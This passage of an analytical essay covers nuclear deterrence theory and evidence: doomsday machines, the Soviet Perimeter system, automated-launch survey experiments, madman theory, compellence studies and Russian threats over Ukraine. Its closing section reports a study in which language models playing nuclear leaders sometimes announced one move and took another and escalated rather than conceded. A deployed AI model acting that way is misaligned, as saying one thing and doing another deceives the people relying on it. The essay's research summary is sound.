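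Kahn described the machine to show that making deterrence as reliable as possible was a poor guide to policy. The machine looks almost ideal for deterring a direct attack, because it would raise the chance of retaliation to nearly 100 per cent, when 9 per cent was enough in the retaliation game. But if deterrence failed, it would automatically kill too many people, with no chance for anyone to intervene. Human control would not solve the problem, because no government would want to spend billions giving a few individuals the power to end the world.

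Kahn also considered using the machine to deter smaller offences. The United States would publish a list of everything the Soviets were forbidden to do, and the computer would blow up the world if they broke a rule. The Soviets would rush to build their own machine and publish their own list. Kahn expected the first rule on each list to forbid the other side from building a doomsday machine, so the two sides could not obey both lists. Drivers in a game of Chicken face the same danger when both throw away their steering wheels.

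Kahn thought most leaders would rather accept a large risk of surprise attack, or make concessions to the point of surrender, than buy such a machine. At first he was wary of discussing it in case some colonel asked for one, but found that almost everyone thought it unacceptable. People were less troubled by what he called a Homicide Pact Machine, which would ensure that each side automatically destroyed the other if deterrence failed. He thought this idea dangerous because some people no longer found it bizarre.

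A doomsday machine has to be public to deter anyone. In Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviets have built one but not yet announced it, and Strangelove complains that secrecy defeats its whole purpose. Slate also notes that a secret machine is good only for retaliation. In the retaliation game, a challenger who doesn't know about the machine still expects to gain 10 by attacking, so he attacks, and the machine lowers the defender's payoff from −100 to −105.

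### How Perimeter worked

The Soviet Union later built a system with some of the same features, and kept it secret. The journalist David Hoffman told Daily Kos (2009) that in the late 1970s Soviet leaders came to fear "decapitation", an attack that would kill them before they could order a response. NATO was preparing to deploy Pershing II missiles in Europe, and Soviet officials believed these were meant to strike the leadership in Moscow.

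A leader who survived might also hesitate. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) recounts a Soviet general's memory of a 1972 exercise in which Leonid Brezhnev had to push a button. Brezhnev trembled and asked his defence minister whether it was definitely an exercise.

The system was called Perimeter, and informally Dead Hand. In November 1984 American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart. Blair later learned from people who had designed and operated the system that this had been a test of it. In his account it worked roughly like this:

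1. In a crisis, the General Staff, the highest military command, sends a special radio station part of the code needed to unlock the missiles. This switches the system on.
2. Sensors look for nuclear explosions nearby, and other equipment checks whether the station can still communicate with the General Staff.
3. If there have been explosions and the General Staff is silent, the station produces a launch order. A small team has to be present.
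4. A buried antenna transmits the order to rocket sites as far as 600 miles away.
5. Rockets at those sites take off and fly over the Soviet missile fields for about half an hour, broadcasting the order.
6. The surviving missiles launch without any action by their own crews.

Accounts differ about what the small team did. Blair wrote that it only carried out mechanical procedures. But Hoffman's obituary of Colonel Valery Yarynich, who had helped perfect the system, describes a handful of duty officers in deep concrete bunkers who might have had to decide whether to retaliate (West Hawaii Today, 2012). Despite its title, Engadget's *The Soviets once tasked an AI with our mutually assured destruction* also leaves the decision to a bunker officer.

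Hines, Mishulovich and Shull's *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (1995), a study for the Pentagon, contains two interviews that disagree even more sharply. In 1992 General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet rocket forces, said that light, radioactivity and air pressure would trigger the system without anyone pushing a button. He added that it was switched off and would be activated only in a crisis. In 1993 the missile specialist Viktor Surikov said that his team had designed the automatic trigger but that the Soviet Union had never built it. He said that the chief of the General Staff had rejected it on Korobushin's advice.

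The version with officers in the bunkers seems more likely. Surikov had wanted the automatic trigger and had no obvious reason to invent its rejection. Korobushin had a reason to make retaliation sound certain, because he was explaining to an American why a strike on the Soviet leadership would have been futile. *Leaders without Reason and Machines without Souls* (Reiter, 2025) also concludes that Perimeter did not let a computer start a war, and that no state has ever done so. But *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) notes continuing disagreement about how the system worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. The commander of the Russian rocket forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was still on duty, but its characteristics and capabilities remain unknown, according to *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019).

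If officers made the decision, Perimeter was closer to the American system of delegation than to Kahn's machine. An attacker would have had to guess whether a junior officer in a bunker would fire after losing his government and probably his family. Given the payoffs in the retaliation game, a one in ten chance that he would fire would have been enough to deter the attacker.

But Yarynich told Hoffman that it was "utter stupidity" to keep the system secret, since it could deter only an adversary who knew about it. Nicholas Thompson reported in Wired in 2009 that Perimeter was also partly meant to restrain the Soviet leaders themselves. A leader who sees a possible attack on radar has only minutes to decide whether to launch his missiles before he loses them. If he knows that someone else can retaliate after his death, he can wait to see whether the warning is real. Perimeter could serve this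 purpose even if the Americans didn't know about it, which could explain the secrecy.

### Would an automated threat work better?

No government is known to have threatened an enemy with a fully automated launch, so there is no historical record of how well such threats work. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested them with survey experiments in Britain. They asked whether an aggressor could use automation to keep what it had seized, whereas the Soviet Perimeter system was designed to retaliate for an attack on the homeland.

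Their story is set in 2030. Russia, still led by Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia, which Britain, as a member of NATO, is committed to defend. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon against targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision. In the other, Russia's artificial intelligence will launch a nuclear weapon automatically if its early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed Putin's order. In the automated version, the system has also been switched on.

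The first study, in September 2023, surveyed 800 members of the British public. It asked how likely Russia was to use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed Putin's red line. Respondents who read about the automated threat put the chance 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read about the other threat. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing the line, at 20 per cent compared with 10.9 per cent. Even so, 42 to 47 per cent of respondents supported crossing it, depending on the version they read.

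Part of this effect might have come from the wording. Participants in the first study read a sentence saying that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision, although a real system might let a person override it. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence, and the matching one about Putin, from a second study of about 1,060 people in February 2024. They used the new wording again in October 2024 with 117 British MPs. Because this sample was small, each MP read both versions, in random order.

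| Effect of automating the threat | First public study | Second public study | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Up 12.3 points | Up | No clear change |
| Support for crossing the line | Down | Down, but possibly by chance | Down about 9 points |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Up more than 13 points | Up | No clear change |

The MPs' answers are puzzling because they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both versions, yet were less willing to cross the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for an unfamiliar machine, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. The MPs may also have thought it would be easier to justify backing down to voters if Britain faced something unprecedented. Either explanation is possible, but neither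 shows that automation made the threat more credible. With so few MPs, I would not put much weight on this one nine-point difference, especially as the second public study didn't clearly find the same effect.

 P-values aside, a sample of 117 can't settle the matter.

All three studies also told respondents that the system was switched on, which a real government would find hard to prove. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) acknowledges that a state is very unlikely to share its source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. It adds that if automation brings an advantage, states have an incentive to claim it falsely. A claim to have automated the launch is therefore cheap talk unless spies can confirm it. If respondents had given the claim only a 50% chance of being true, the 12.3-point effect might have shrunk to about 6.

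### False alarms

An automated system may also fire when nobody has attacked. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the computer was wrong and reported a malfunction. In June 1980 American bomber crews started their engines twice in four days because of false warnings, which Borning (1987) traces to a faulty chip in a communications computer.

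A loss of communications can also be misleading. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation describes an incident in which American bomber headquarters lost all its lines to the air defence command at once because a motor had overheated at a relay station in Colorado. The lines were supposed to be independent, but they all ran through that station. Perimeter required signs of an explosion as well as a loss of communications, which made a mistake much less likely, though a single accident could conceivably have produced both.

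A machine is worth having only if it prevents more wars than it starts. Suppose the chance of an attack is 1 per cent a year without the machine and zero with it. If the defender loses 100 in an unanswered attack and 105 in a mutual war, the machine reduces his expected loss only if its chance of firing by mistake is below about 0.95 per cent a year. If the chance of an attack without it were only one in ten thousand a year, the machine would have to be a hundred times more reliable. That is a good reason to leave it off except in a crisis, as Korobushin said the Soviets did. But Blair thought that the risk of an accidental launch also rises in a crisis.

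False alarms weaken the threat itself as well. Let *p* be the chance that the machine fires if the challenger attacks, and *q* the chance that it fires even if he doesn't. Attacking brings him 10 − 110*p* on average, as before, but staying at home now brings him −100*q* instead of 0. He is deterred only if

*p* > (10 + 100*q*)/110.

If *q* is zero, the threshold is still 9 per cent. Each percentage point of *q* raises it by about 0.9 points, because a challenger who may be destroyed anyway has less to lose by attacking.

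In the first British study, automation raised the perceived chance of deliberate punishment by 12.3 points and the perceived chance of an accident by more than 13. With these payoffs, the second increase raises the threshold by about 12 points and cancels nearly all the benefit of the first. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident might instead encourage the target to back down. That makes sense only if Russia would switch the machine off once NATO complied.

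The United States, Britain, France and China have made some public commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but Russia has not. Horowitz expects states to take fewer risks with automation when they are confident that their weapons would survive a first strike. A government that fears decapitation has more reason to hand the decision to a machine. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States needs its own dead hand.

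### The political uses of madness

A leader who seems mad might achieve some of the same effect without a machine. In his 1959 lecture "The Political Uses of Madness", Daniel Ellsberg argued that an apparently unbalanced leader can benefit from threats that no sensible person would carry out. His main example was Hitler. The victim only has to think the leader's madness likely enough to make defiance too risky.

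Schelling similarly argued that a man who comes to the door and threatens to stab himself unless he gets ten dollars is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. He saw madness as one of several weaknesses that could become an advantage in bargaining, though Reiter notes that Schelling was speaking fairly hypothetically.

Richard Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to think he might do anything to end the war, an idea he called his "Madman Theory," according to his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman. In October 1969 Nixon secretly raised the readiness of American nuclear forces, and bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew patrols near Alaska. Scott Sagan and Jeremi Suri, in *The Madman Nuclear Alert* (2003), concluded that he hoped to frighten the Soviet Union into pressing North Vietnam for concessions. No such concessions followed, and the war went on for years.

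The alert was a poor signal. Nixon hid it from the American public and did not tell Moscow plainly what it was for, so Soviet leaders had to work out what he wanted as well as whether he meant it. The flights were also weak evidence that he was mad, because a calm president could have ordered them.

Ranting about nuclear war to seem mad is cheap talk, like a lenient father saying "I mean it". If it worked, every sane leader would do it, so a challenger could not tell from the ranting whether a leader was mad.

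Reiter finds no case of a leader who won a concession by feigning madness. Mao, Khrushchev and Nixon all tried and failed, and observers usually dismissed such behaviour as an act. He also argues that suicidally mad people don't become national leaders, presumably because gaining power takes judgement and the trust of others. If challengers know this, they have even less reason to take a leader's rant seriously.

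Survey evidence is slightly more favorable to the theory. In *Madman or Mad Genius?* (2023), Schwartz reported five experiments in which apparent madness gave leaders limited advantages against foreign adversaries but also lost them support at home, which could cancel the benefit.

### Mad enough to fire, sane enough to stop

Deterrence also requires the challenger to believe that he will be safe if he complies. An unstable leader might have a 30 per cent chance of retaliating against an attack, but a 25 per cent chance of striking even if left alone. The challenger's average payoff is then −23 if he attacks and −25 if he does not, so he attacks. A steadier leader who would never strike unprovoked deters him easily with only a 15 per cent chance of retaliating.

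In *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (2019), the political scientist Roseanne McManus uses two distinctions to separate useful madness from harmful madness. The first is whether a leader seems to calculate rationally but with extreme preferences, or seems not to weigh consequences at all. The second is whether the madness is limited to a particular situation or is part of the leader's character.

| | Limited to one situation | Part of his character |
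|---|---|---|
| Extreme preferences | Would accept ruin over one territory | Would accept ruin over almost anything |
| Doesn't weigh consequences | Loses control over one issue | Is generally erratic |

McManus argues that extreme preferences about a single situation help most in bargaining. A leader who would risk everything for one province can make a frightening threat about it and still be trusted to leave other places alone. Hitler's career seems to fit this argument. In 1938 Britain and France gave him the Sudetenland, a German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia, hoping that this would satisfy him. When he occupied Prague the following March, they concluded that it had not and promised to defend Poland.

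In *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2021), McManus compared leaders' reputations for madness with how they fared in disputes. Leaders with such a reputation were worse at deterring challenges in general. In crises they sometimes did worse and sometimes better, depending on the conditions. This fits the dilemma, since a challenger may see little point in restraint towards someone he can't trust to reciprocate it. But these leaders differ from others in many ways, so the comparison can't prove that their reputations were the cause.

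Donald Trump has openly cultivated an image of unpredictability. In 2017 he threatened North Korea with "fire and fury", but North Korea tested another long-range missile that November and kept its arsenal. In 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that he would not need to use force to stop a Chinese blockade of Taiwan because Xi Jinping knew he was crazy. A leader who describes his own madness as a bargaining asset shows that he has thought about how to use it, which makes the madness less convincing.

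Putin's threats have caused more alarm. Reiter reports that after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, American intelligence officials debated whether Putin was mad or only pretending. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, American agencies at one point put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50 per cent if Russia's lines in southern Ukraine collapsed. That estimate depended on the battlefield, so it seems to have reflected a fear of what a leader facing defeat might do, whether or not he was sane.

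## Whether states bind themselves and whether nuclear threats work

When a deterrent threat works, no army crosses the border, and historians have to guess whether the threat prevented an attack or whether no attack was planned. Failed threats are easier to find because they end in war or lost territory. A list of crises is therefore a poor sample of the cases where threats mattered, and governments distort it further by choosing which crises to enter.

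### When the most credible threats seem to fail

The selection effects that Fearon described, which complicate the study of reputation, can also make effective threats look ineffective. Suppose a defender protects two allies, each with a hundred possible challengers. Ninety of each hundred are opportunists, who gain 4 if the defender does nothing but lose 4 if it threatens war and they have to drop their demand. The other ten want the territory so badly that they would attack even if they were sure of a fight. Everyone believes the defender is 80 per cent likely to threaten war for the first ally and 20 per cent likely for the second.

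An opportunist would average 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 4 = −2.4 from a demand on the first ally and 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 4 = 2.4 from a demand on the second, so he makes a demand only on the second.

| | First ally | Second ally |
|---|---|---|
| Challengers who stay away | 90 | 0 |
| Challengers who make a demand | 10 | 100 |
| Demands that the defender answers with a threat | 8 | 20 |
| Threats that work | 0 | 18 |

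The first ally is far safer than the second, since the defender abandons it to two challengers in a hundred, compared with eighty for the second. But a researcher who studied only the crises would find that threats made for the first ally never worked, while those made for the second worked nine times in ten. Fearon adds that a defender has more reason to bluff when it expects to face opportunists, so the threats that succeed most often may also be the least sincere.

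Fearon used this argument to explain a dispute from the late 1980s. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett had counted 58 crises in which a state threatened to defend someone else, and judged that the threat worked in 34, or 59 per cent. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein accepted only ten of the cases as real tests of deterrence, counted at most two of those as successes, and blamed the failures on the psychology of leaders under pressure. But they had discarded the cases in which they saw too little evidence that the challenger meant to attack or the defender meant to fight. In the example, discarding such cases would remove most of the second ally's crises and leave those with determined challengers, whom hardly any threat could stop.

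Two of Fearon's historical cases show why it matters whether a state already expects its opponent to resist. In 1903 Germany sent gunboats to make Venezuela pay its debts, expecting the United States to stay out. Theodore Roosevelt then gathered a large fleet in the Caribbean, and Germany accepted arbitration, although it was far from clear that he would have gone to war. In 1914 Austria-Hungary expected Serbia to fight before it sent its ultimatum. Serbia's mobilisation was entirely convincing, but it did not deter the Austrians because they had already allowed for it.

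These cases fit the argument well, but Fearon picked them to illustrate it, so we can't use them to estimate how often selection reverses the true pattern. They still show why the success rate of threats made during crises is a poor measure of how well threats prevent crises.

Counting how often crises begin avoids part of the problem. Brookings' *Nuclear credibility in theory and in practice*, published in September 2026, examines whether different American nuclear strategies go with few nuclear crises or with many. That is closer to what a government wants to know when it chooses a strategy. But presidents don't choose strategies at random. If a tough strategy halved the number of crises, but presidents adopted it only against rivals who were three times as dangerous, the years with the tough strategy would still have 50 per cent more crises than the others.

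### Do nuclear weapons help a state get its way?

Instances of deterrence may be too hard to observe to count, but compellence leaves more evidence because one side makes a demand and the other either complies or doesn't. In January 2013 the journal *International Organization* published two studies of nuclear coercion that seemed to contradict each other. CNAS's *How worried should U.S. policymakers be about nuclear blackmail?* (2014) compared them.

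In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) analyzed more than 200 military threats from 1918 to 2001 that demanded something of the target. Nuclear-armed states were no more likely than other states to get what they demanded, even after allowing for selection. Their explanation was that a coercer needs either the means to seize what it wants or a way to punish refusal without much harm to itself. Nuclear weapons are poorly suited to conquest, and using them would have severe consequences for the user. *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book, reached the same conclusion.

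In the other study, Matthew Kroenig looked only at crises between nuclear-armed states and found that the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to prevail. He argued that it would suffer less in a nuclear war and could therefore run greater risks. This follows from the arithmetic of brinkmanship, in which a side that would gain 10 by winning and lose 100 in a war accepts a risk of war of up to 9 per cent. If superiority cut its loss to 50, it would accept up to 17 per cent. But if both sides could still destroy each other's cities, superiority might cut the loss only to 95, which would raise the limit to just 9.5 per cent.

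Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal had earlier found that a state with nuclear weapons did better against an opponent without them, but that the advantage shrank or disappeared when both sides had them.

In their 2024 draft *Compelling with the Bomb?*, Downes and Glaser checked how many cases in each study contained an actual nuclear threat.

| Study | What it counts | Number of cases | Share with a nuclear threat |
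|---|---|---|---|
| Sechser and Fuhrmann | Demands made by nuclear-armed states | 50 threats | 12% |
| Kroenig | Pairs of nuclear-armed opponents in a crisis | 52 pairs in 20 crises | 17% |
| Beardsley and Asal | Pairs in a crisis with at least one nuclear-armed state | 79 pairs in 36 crises | 6% |

Ten of the fifty demands succeeded, and only two of those came with even an implied threat of nuclear attack. As Sechser and Fuhrmann acknowledge, these studies therefore provide little evidence about whether nuclear threats work. They test whether owning nuclear weapons, or owning more of them, is associated with success.

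The studies also disagree because they measure different kinds of success. A state can win a crisis without demanding anything, for instance by deterring an attack. A larger arsenal might help deter attacks without helping to extract concessions. On the politics blog Duck of Minerva, Kroenig instead blamed the other study's data. He called its list of threats new and untested, whereas scholars had for years used his source, a database of international crises. That is a reason to check the newer list but not to reject it, and a long-used crisis database can still be unsuitable for studying threats. His 52 pairs come from only 20 crises, so several entries often describe the same event.

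The two sides contradict each other on whether a larger arsenal helps a state coerce a nuclear-armed target. Sechser and Fuhrmann found that it didn't. The question still matters for policy because some theorists want the United States to seek nuclear superiority again. Preble and Ruiz (2026) argue against them in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*. Under mutual assured destruction, the sceptics have the better case, since the advantage Kroenig describes depends on one side suffering much less than the other.

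### Ten nuclear threats

Downes and Glaser looked for cases since 1945 in which a state demanded a change and threatened, openly or by its actions, to use a nuclear weapon if the target refused. They found ten such threats, three of which succeeded. They left out Britain's 1982 war with Argentina over the Falklands, for example, because Britain made no nuclear threat.

| Year | Who threatened whom | Demand | How the threat arose | Did it work? |
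|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | United States, Japan | Surrender | Surprise | Yes |
| 1956 | Soviet Union, Britain and France | Leave the Suez Canal area | Surprise | No |
| 1958 | Soviet Union, Western powers | Leave West Berlin | Selection | No |
| 1961 | Soviet Union, Western powers | Leave West Berlin | Selection | No |
| 1962 | United States, Soviet Union | Remove missiles from Cuba | Both | Yes |
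| 1969 (June) | Soviet Union, China | Return to border talks | Selection | No |
| 1969 (August) | Soviet Union, China | Return to border talks | Selection | Yes |
| 1969 (October) | United States, Soviet Union and North Vietnam | End the Vietnam War | Selection | No |
| 1973 | United States, Egypt | Drop a request for American and Soviet troops | Surprise | No |
| 2001–02 | India, Pakistan | Stop supporting militants and hand over suspects | Selection | No |

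*Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (2026) distinguishes selection from surprise. In most crises, the target knows that its opponent has nuclear weapons and could have given in earlier. Because of this selection, a target that is still resisting when the nuclear threat comes probably cares a great deal about the dispute or is well armed. The size of the two arsenals then no longer predicts who will win, because both sides have already taken it into account by then. The outcome depends on surprise, meaning what each side learns about the other during the crisis.

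The Soviet threats to China show how this can happen. In June 1969 Soviet bombers practised attacks on mock-ups of Chinese nuclear sites, but China still refused to return to the border talks. In August Soviet officials began asking other governments how they would react to a strike on those sites, and China then agreed to talk. The two arsenals had barely changed between June and August, but the enquiries suggested that Moscow was seriously considering an attack.

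A surprise threat is different because the target did not expect it when it entered the conflict. Japan did not know in 1941 that it would face an atomic bomb, so the American advantage was new information. In such cases, Downes and Glaser expect a state that can do much more nuclear damage than its opponent to have an advantage.

This account explains the record better than the claims that nuclear weapons never compel or that bigger arsenals usually do. But it is hard to test, because in crises that arise through selection it predicts a mixture of successes and failures that nobody could forecast, and almost any list of cases would fit that prediction. The argument about surprise rests mostly on Japan, where the United States had already destroyed a city and the Soviet Union entered the war two days later.

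Ten cases are also too few to establish how often such threats work. If they were a random sample, a success rate of 30 per cent would be compatible with a true rate from about 7 to 65 per cent. That 30 per cent includes the Cuban missile crisis as an American success, although Downes and Glaser accept that both sides achieved something. If the crisis were not counted as a success, the rate would fall to 20 per cent.

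The list could also be missing threats that nobody needed to make, because a frightened target might concede before its opponent demanded anything. Downes and Glaser doubt that this has happened, since a concession large enough to matter would be easy to see, and a target has good reason to wait in case the threat never comes. They accept that the opposite bias is possible. If governments avoid threatening opponents who seem determined, the threats they do make will succeed more often than a threat chosen at random would.

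### The freedom to avoid the wrong war

Reiter argues in his 2025 book *Untied Hands* that states mostly don't make nuclear threats credible in the way Schelling described, by binding themselves to fight. Doing so makes a threat more believable, but it also removes the freedom to stay out of what Reiter calls the wrong war. Nuclear weapons make such a war so terrible that leaders would rather keep that freedom and accept a less credible threat. When they do bind themselves, they do it as loosely as they can.

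Reiter's findings on treaty loopholes, accidental war, automated launch and feigned madness are part of this argument. He also argues that Moscow was not trying to create a risk of accidental war when Soviet aircraft flew dangerously close to Western planes during the Berlin blockade of 1948. He doesn't think brinkmanship kept China from invading Taiwan in 1954 or 1958. He thinks all the major Cold War crises, including the one over Cuba, were much less dangerous than people usually believe.

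Reiter expects leaders to prefer sunk costs, which leave them free to decide later. Fearon's 1997 games predict the opposite, because in them a resolved defender already knows that he will fight and so loses nothing by tying his hands. But a real government signs a treaty or makes a pledge years before it knows what the war would be like.

Suppose a defender gets a payoff of −20 if he does nothing when an ally is attacked. Half of the possible wars would go fairly well and give him −15, and the other half would go badly and give him −80. If he stays free to choose, he fights only the first kind and loses 17.5 on average in each attack. If he binds himself to fight, he fights both kinds and loses 47.5 on average. The table adds guesses about how much each policy reduces the chance of an attack.

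| Policy | Chance of attack | Average loss if attacked | Overall expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay free, send no signal | 10% | 17.5 | 1.75 |
| Bind himself to fight | 4% | 47.5 | 1.90 |
| Stay free, sink a cost of 0.3 | 6% | 17.5 | 1.35 |

Binding prevents the most attacks but is the worst policy. It would be better than staying free without a signal only if it reduced the chance of attack to below about 3.7 per cent. The sunk-cost signal does best here because it deters some attacks without forcing the defender into a bad war. Binding would be the best policy if it deterred the challenger enough, which may be why governments occasionally choose it.

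The rarity of binding therefore doesn't refute the theory of commitment, because states should seldom bind themselves if doing so has serious drawbacks. Reiter doesn't claim that binding would be useless, and he thinks states avoid some forms of it precisely because they would work. His evidence does undermine the historical claim that American governments routinely protected their allies by tying their own hands. If they seldom did so, binding can't explain why so few nuclear guarantees were ever tested.

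His claim that states bind themselves no more than necessary is hard to disprove, because a critic would have to show how much was necessary. The preference for sunk costs also needs qualifying, since Altman and Quek found almost no pure examples of sunk-cost signals, and governments may value the forces they buy more than the signal that buying them sends.

Selection affects part of the evidence too. Reiter examined attempts at coercion by or against nuclear-armed states to see whether fear of accidental war wins concessions. If that fear works mainly by keeping governments out of crises, its successes would not be in the data. His evidence on leaders' intentions is less exposed to this problem because it comes from records of their decisions and doesn't depend on whether the threats succeeded.

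### Russian threats over Ukraine

Russia's war in Ukraine is the longest recent test of nuclear threats. In the RAND study *The Effectiveness of Russian Nuclear Signaling in the Ukraine War*, Reif (2026) identifies three purposes of Russia's nuclear signals since February 2022: deterring Western intervention, limiting outside support for Kyiv, and compelling Ukraine to capitulate. Other evidence suggests that Russia's success has varied widely across the three.

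NATO has not sent its forces to fight in Ukraine, which CNA (2025), an American research organisation, counts as a success for Russian coercion. CISAC's *Russia, nuclear threats, and nuclear signaling*, written after 20 months of war, called the success of the signals limited at best but allowed that they might have kept American and NATO forces out. President Biden had ruled out sending American troops to fight in Ukraine before the invasion began, so the threats can't have first persuaded him to stay out. He might have stayed out simply because Russia had nuclear weapons, which is how Bundy thought deterrence worked.

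Russia failed to stop Western military aid to Ukraine but may have slowed it. *For as Long as It Works* (Idarand, 2025) argues that Western governments set red lines for themselves and hesitated over what to send, and that their caution is doing Ukraine great harm. Fear of escalation surely contributed to the delays, but so did shortages, training and domestic politics. The donors ended up using salami tactics against Russia. They sent rocket artillery, then tanks, then fighter aircraft, and no single delivery seemed worth a nuclear war.

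The third aim has failed most clearly. Ukraine did not capitulate. *Reading Russia's Nuclear Threats* (Stulberg 2026) describes how, by July 2026, Ukraine was striking deep inside Russia and had attacked bombers that carry nuclear weapons. Fearon's argument suggests that further threats would have little effect, because Ukraine had already chosen to fight a nuclear-armed state for its survival. The overall pattern also fits Sechser and Fuhrmann's view that nuclear weapons are better at deterring than at compelling. One war can't prove that view, especially since Russia demanded much more of Ukraine than of NATO.

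Voice of America counted 135 Russian nuclear threats between February 2022 and the end of 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that most were frightening remarks about Russia's strength, or gestures without any change in the readiness of its nuclear forces. It makes an exception for late September and early October 2022, when public and secret evidence suggested that Russian military leaders were preparing for the possible use of smaller nuclear weapons to stop a Ukrainian advance.

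Bayes's rule shows why officials could give little weight to speeches but worry about preparations. Suppose the chance that Russia is about to use a nuclear weapon is 1 per cent in an ordinary week. If Russian officials make threats in nine out of ten weeks when Russia is about to use one, and in eight out of ten weeks when it is not, hearing a threat raises the estimate only to 1.1 per cent. If Russia moves warheads in half of the dangerous weeks and in one safe week in a hundred, seeing warheads move raises the estimate to about 34 per cent.

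CNA's *Moscow Does Not Believe in Tears* (2024) describes Russian specialists debating whether Moscow's nuclear messages were still credible and whether it needed new measures to restore their effect. The debate suggests that the threats were not plainly working, although some of these specialists want a more aggressive policy and so have a reason to say that the current one is failing.

Russia's conduct fits Reiter's argument fairly well. Its leaders kept their threats vague enough to abandon, and abandoned many. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review* suggests that Russia may also have referred to nuclear weapons to convey that Putin saw Ukraine's fate as nearly a matter of Russia's survival. If so, repeating the threats weakened the message, much as Sukin and Seitz argue.

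The absence of a nuclear strike after 135 threats is weak evidence that the next threat is empty, because a government that held back when it expected to win might act differently when it expects to lose. Stulberg reports that many observers dismissed the threats once the fears of 2022 had passed and criticised Western governments for delaying aid. He thinks Russian setbacks and Ukrainian strikes have since made a nuclear response more believable.

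### Crises between language models

Because there have been so few nuclear crises, some researchers simulate them. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model announced what it would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of the 268 moves at the nuclear level, which included alerts and threats as well as strikes. They de-escalated after 18 per cent of the moves that reached the use of tactical nuclear weapons. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

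The result shows that nuclear threats can provoke as easily as they intimidate when the players behave like these models. We can't infer from it how often threats would intimidate a government, because the models had no cities to lose, and Payne suggests that they may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev. His scenarios were also deliberately artificial. Some included a warning that a player's opportunity might not come again, and some ended at a fixed deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all its games without a deadline and won three-quarters of those with one, so the instructions strongly affected the outcomes.

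The results also depended on which models played. In the same alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated quickly to threats of strategic nuclear war, whereas two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Every game also began in the middle of a crisis, so neither side could choose whether to enter one. That choice is central to Fearon's argument, and without it the simulations could not test whether a threat would deter a challenger from entering a crisis.
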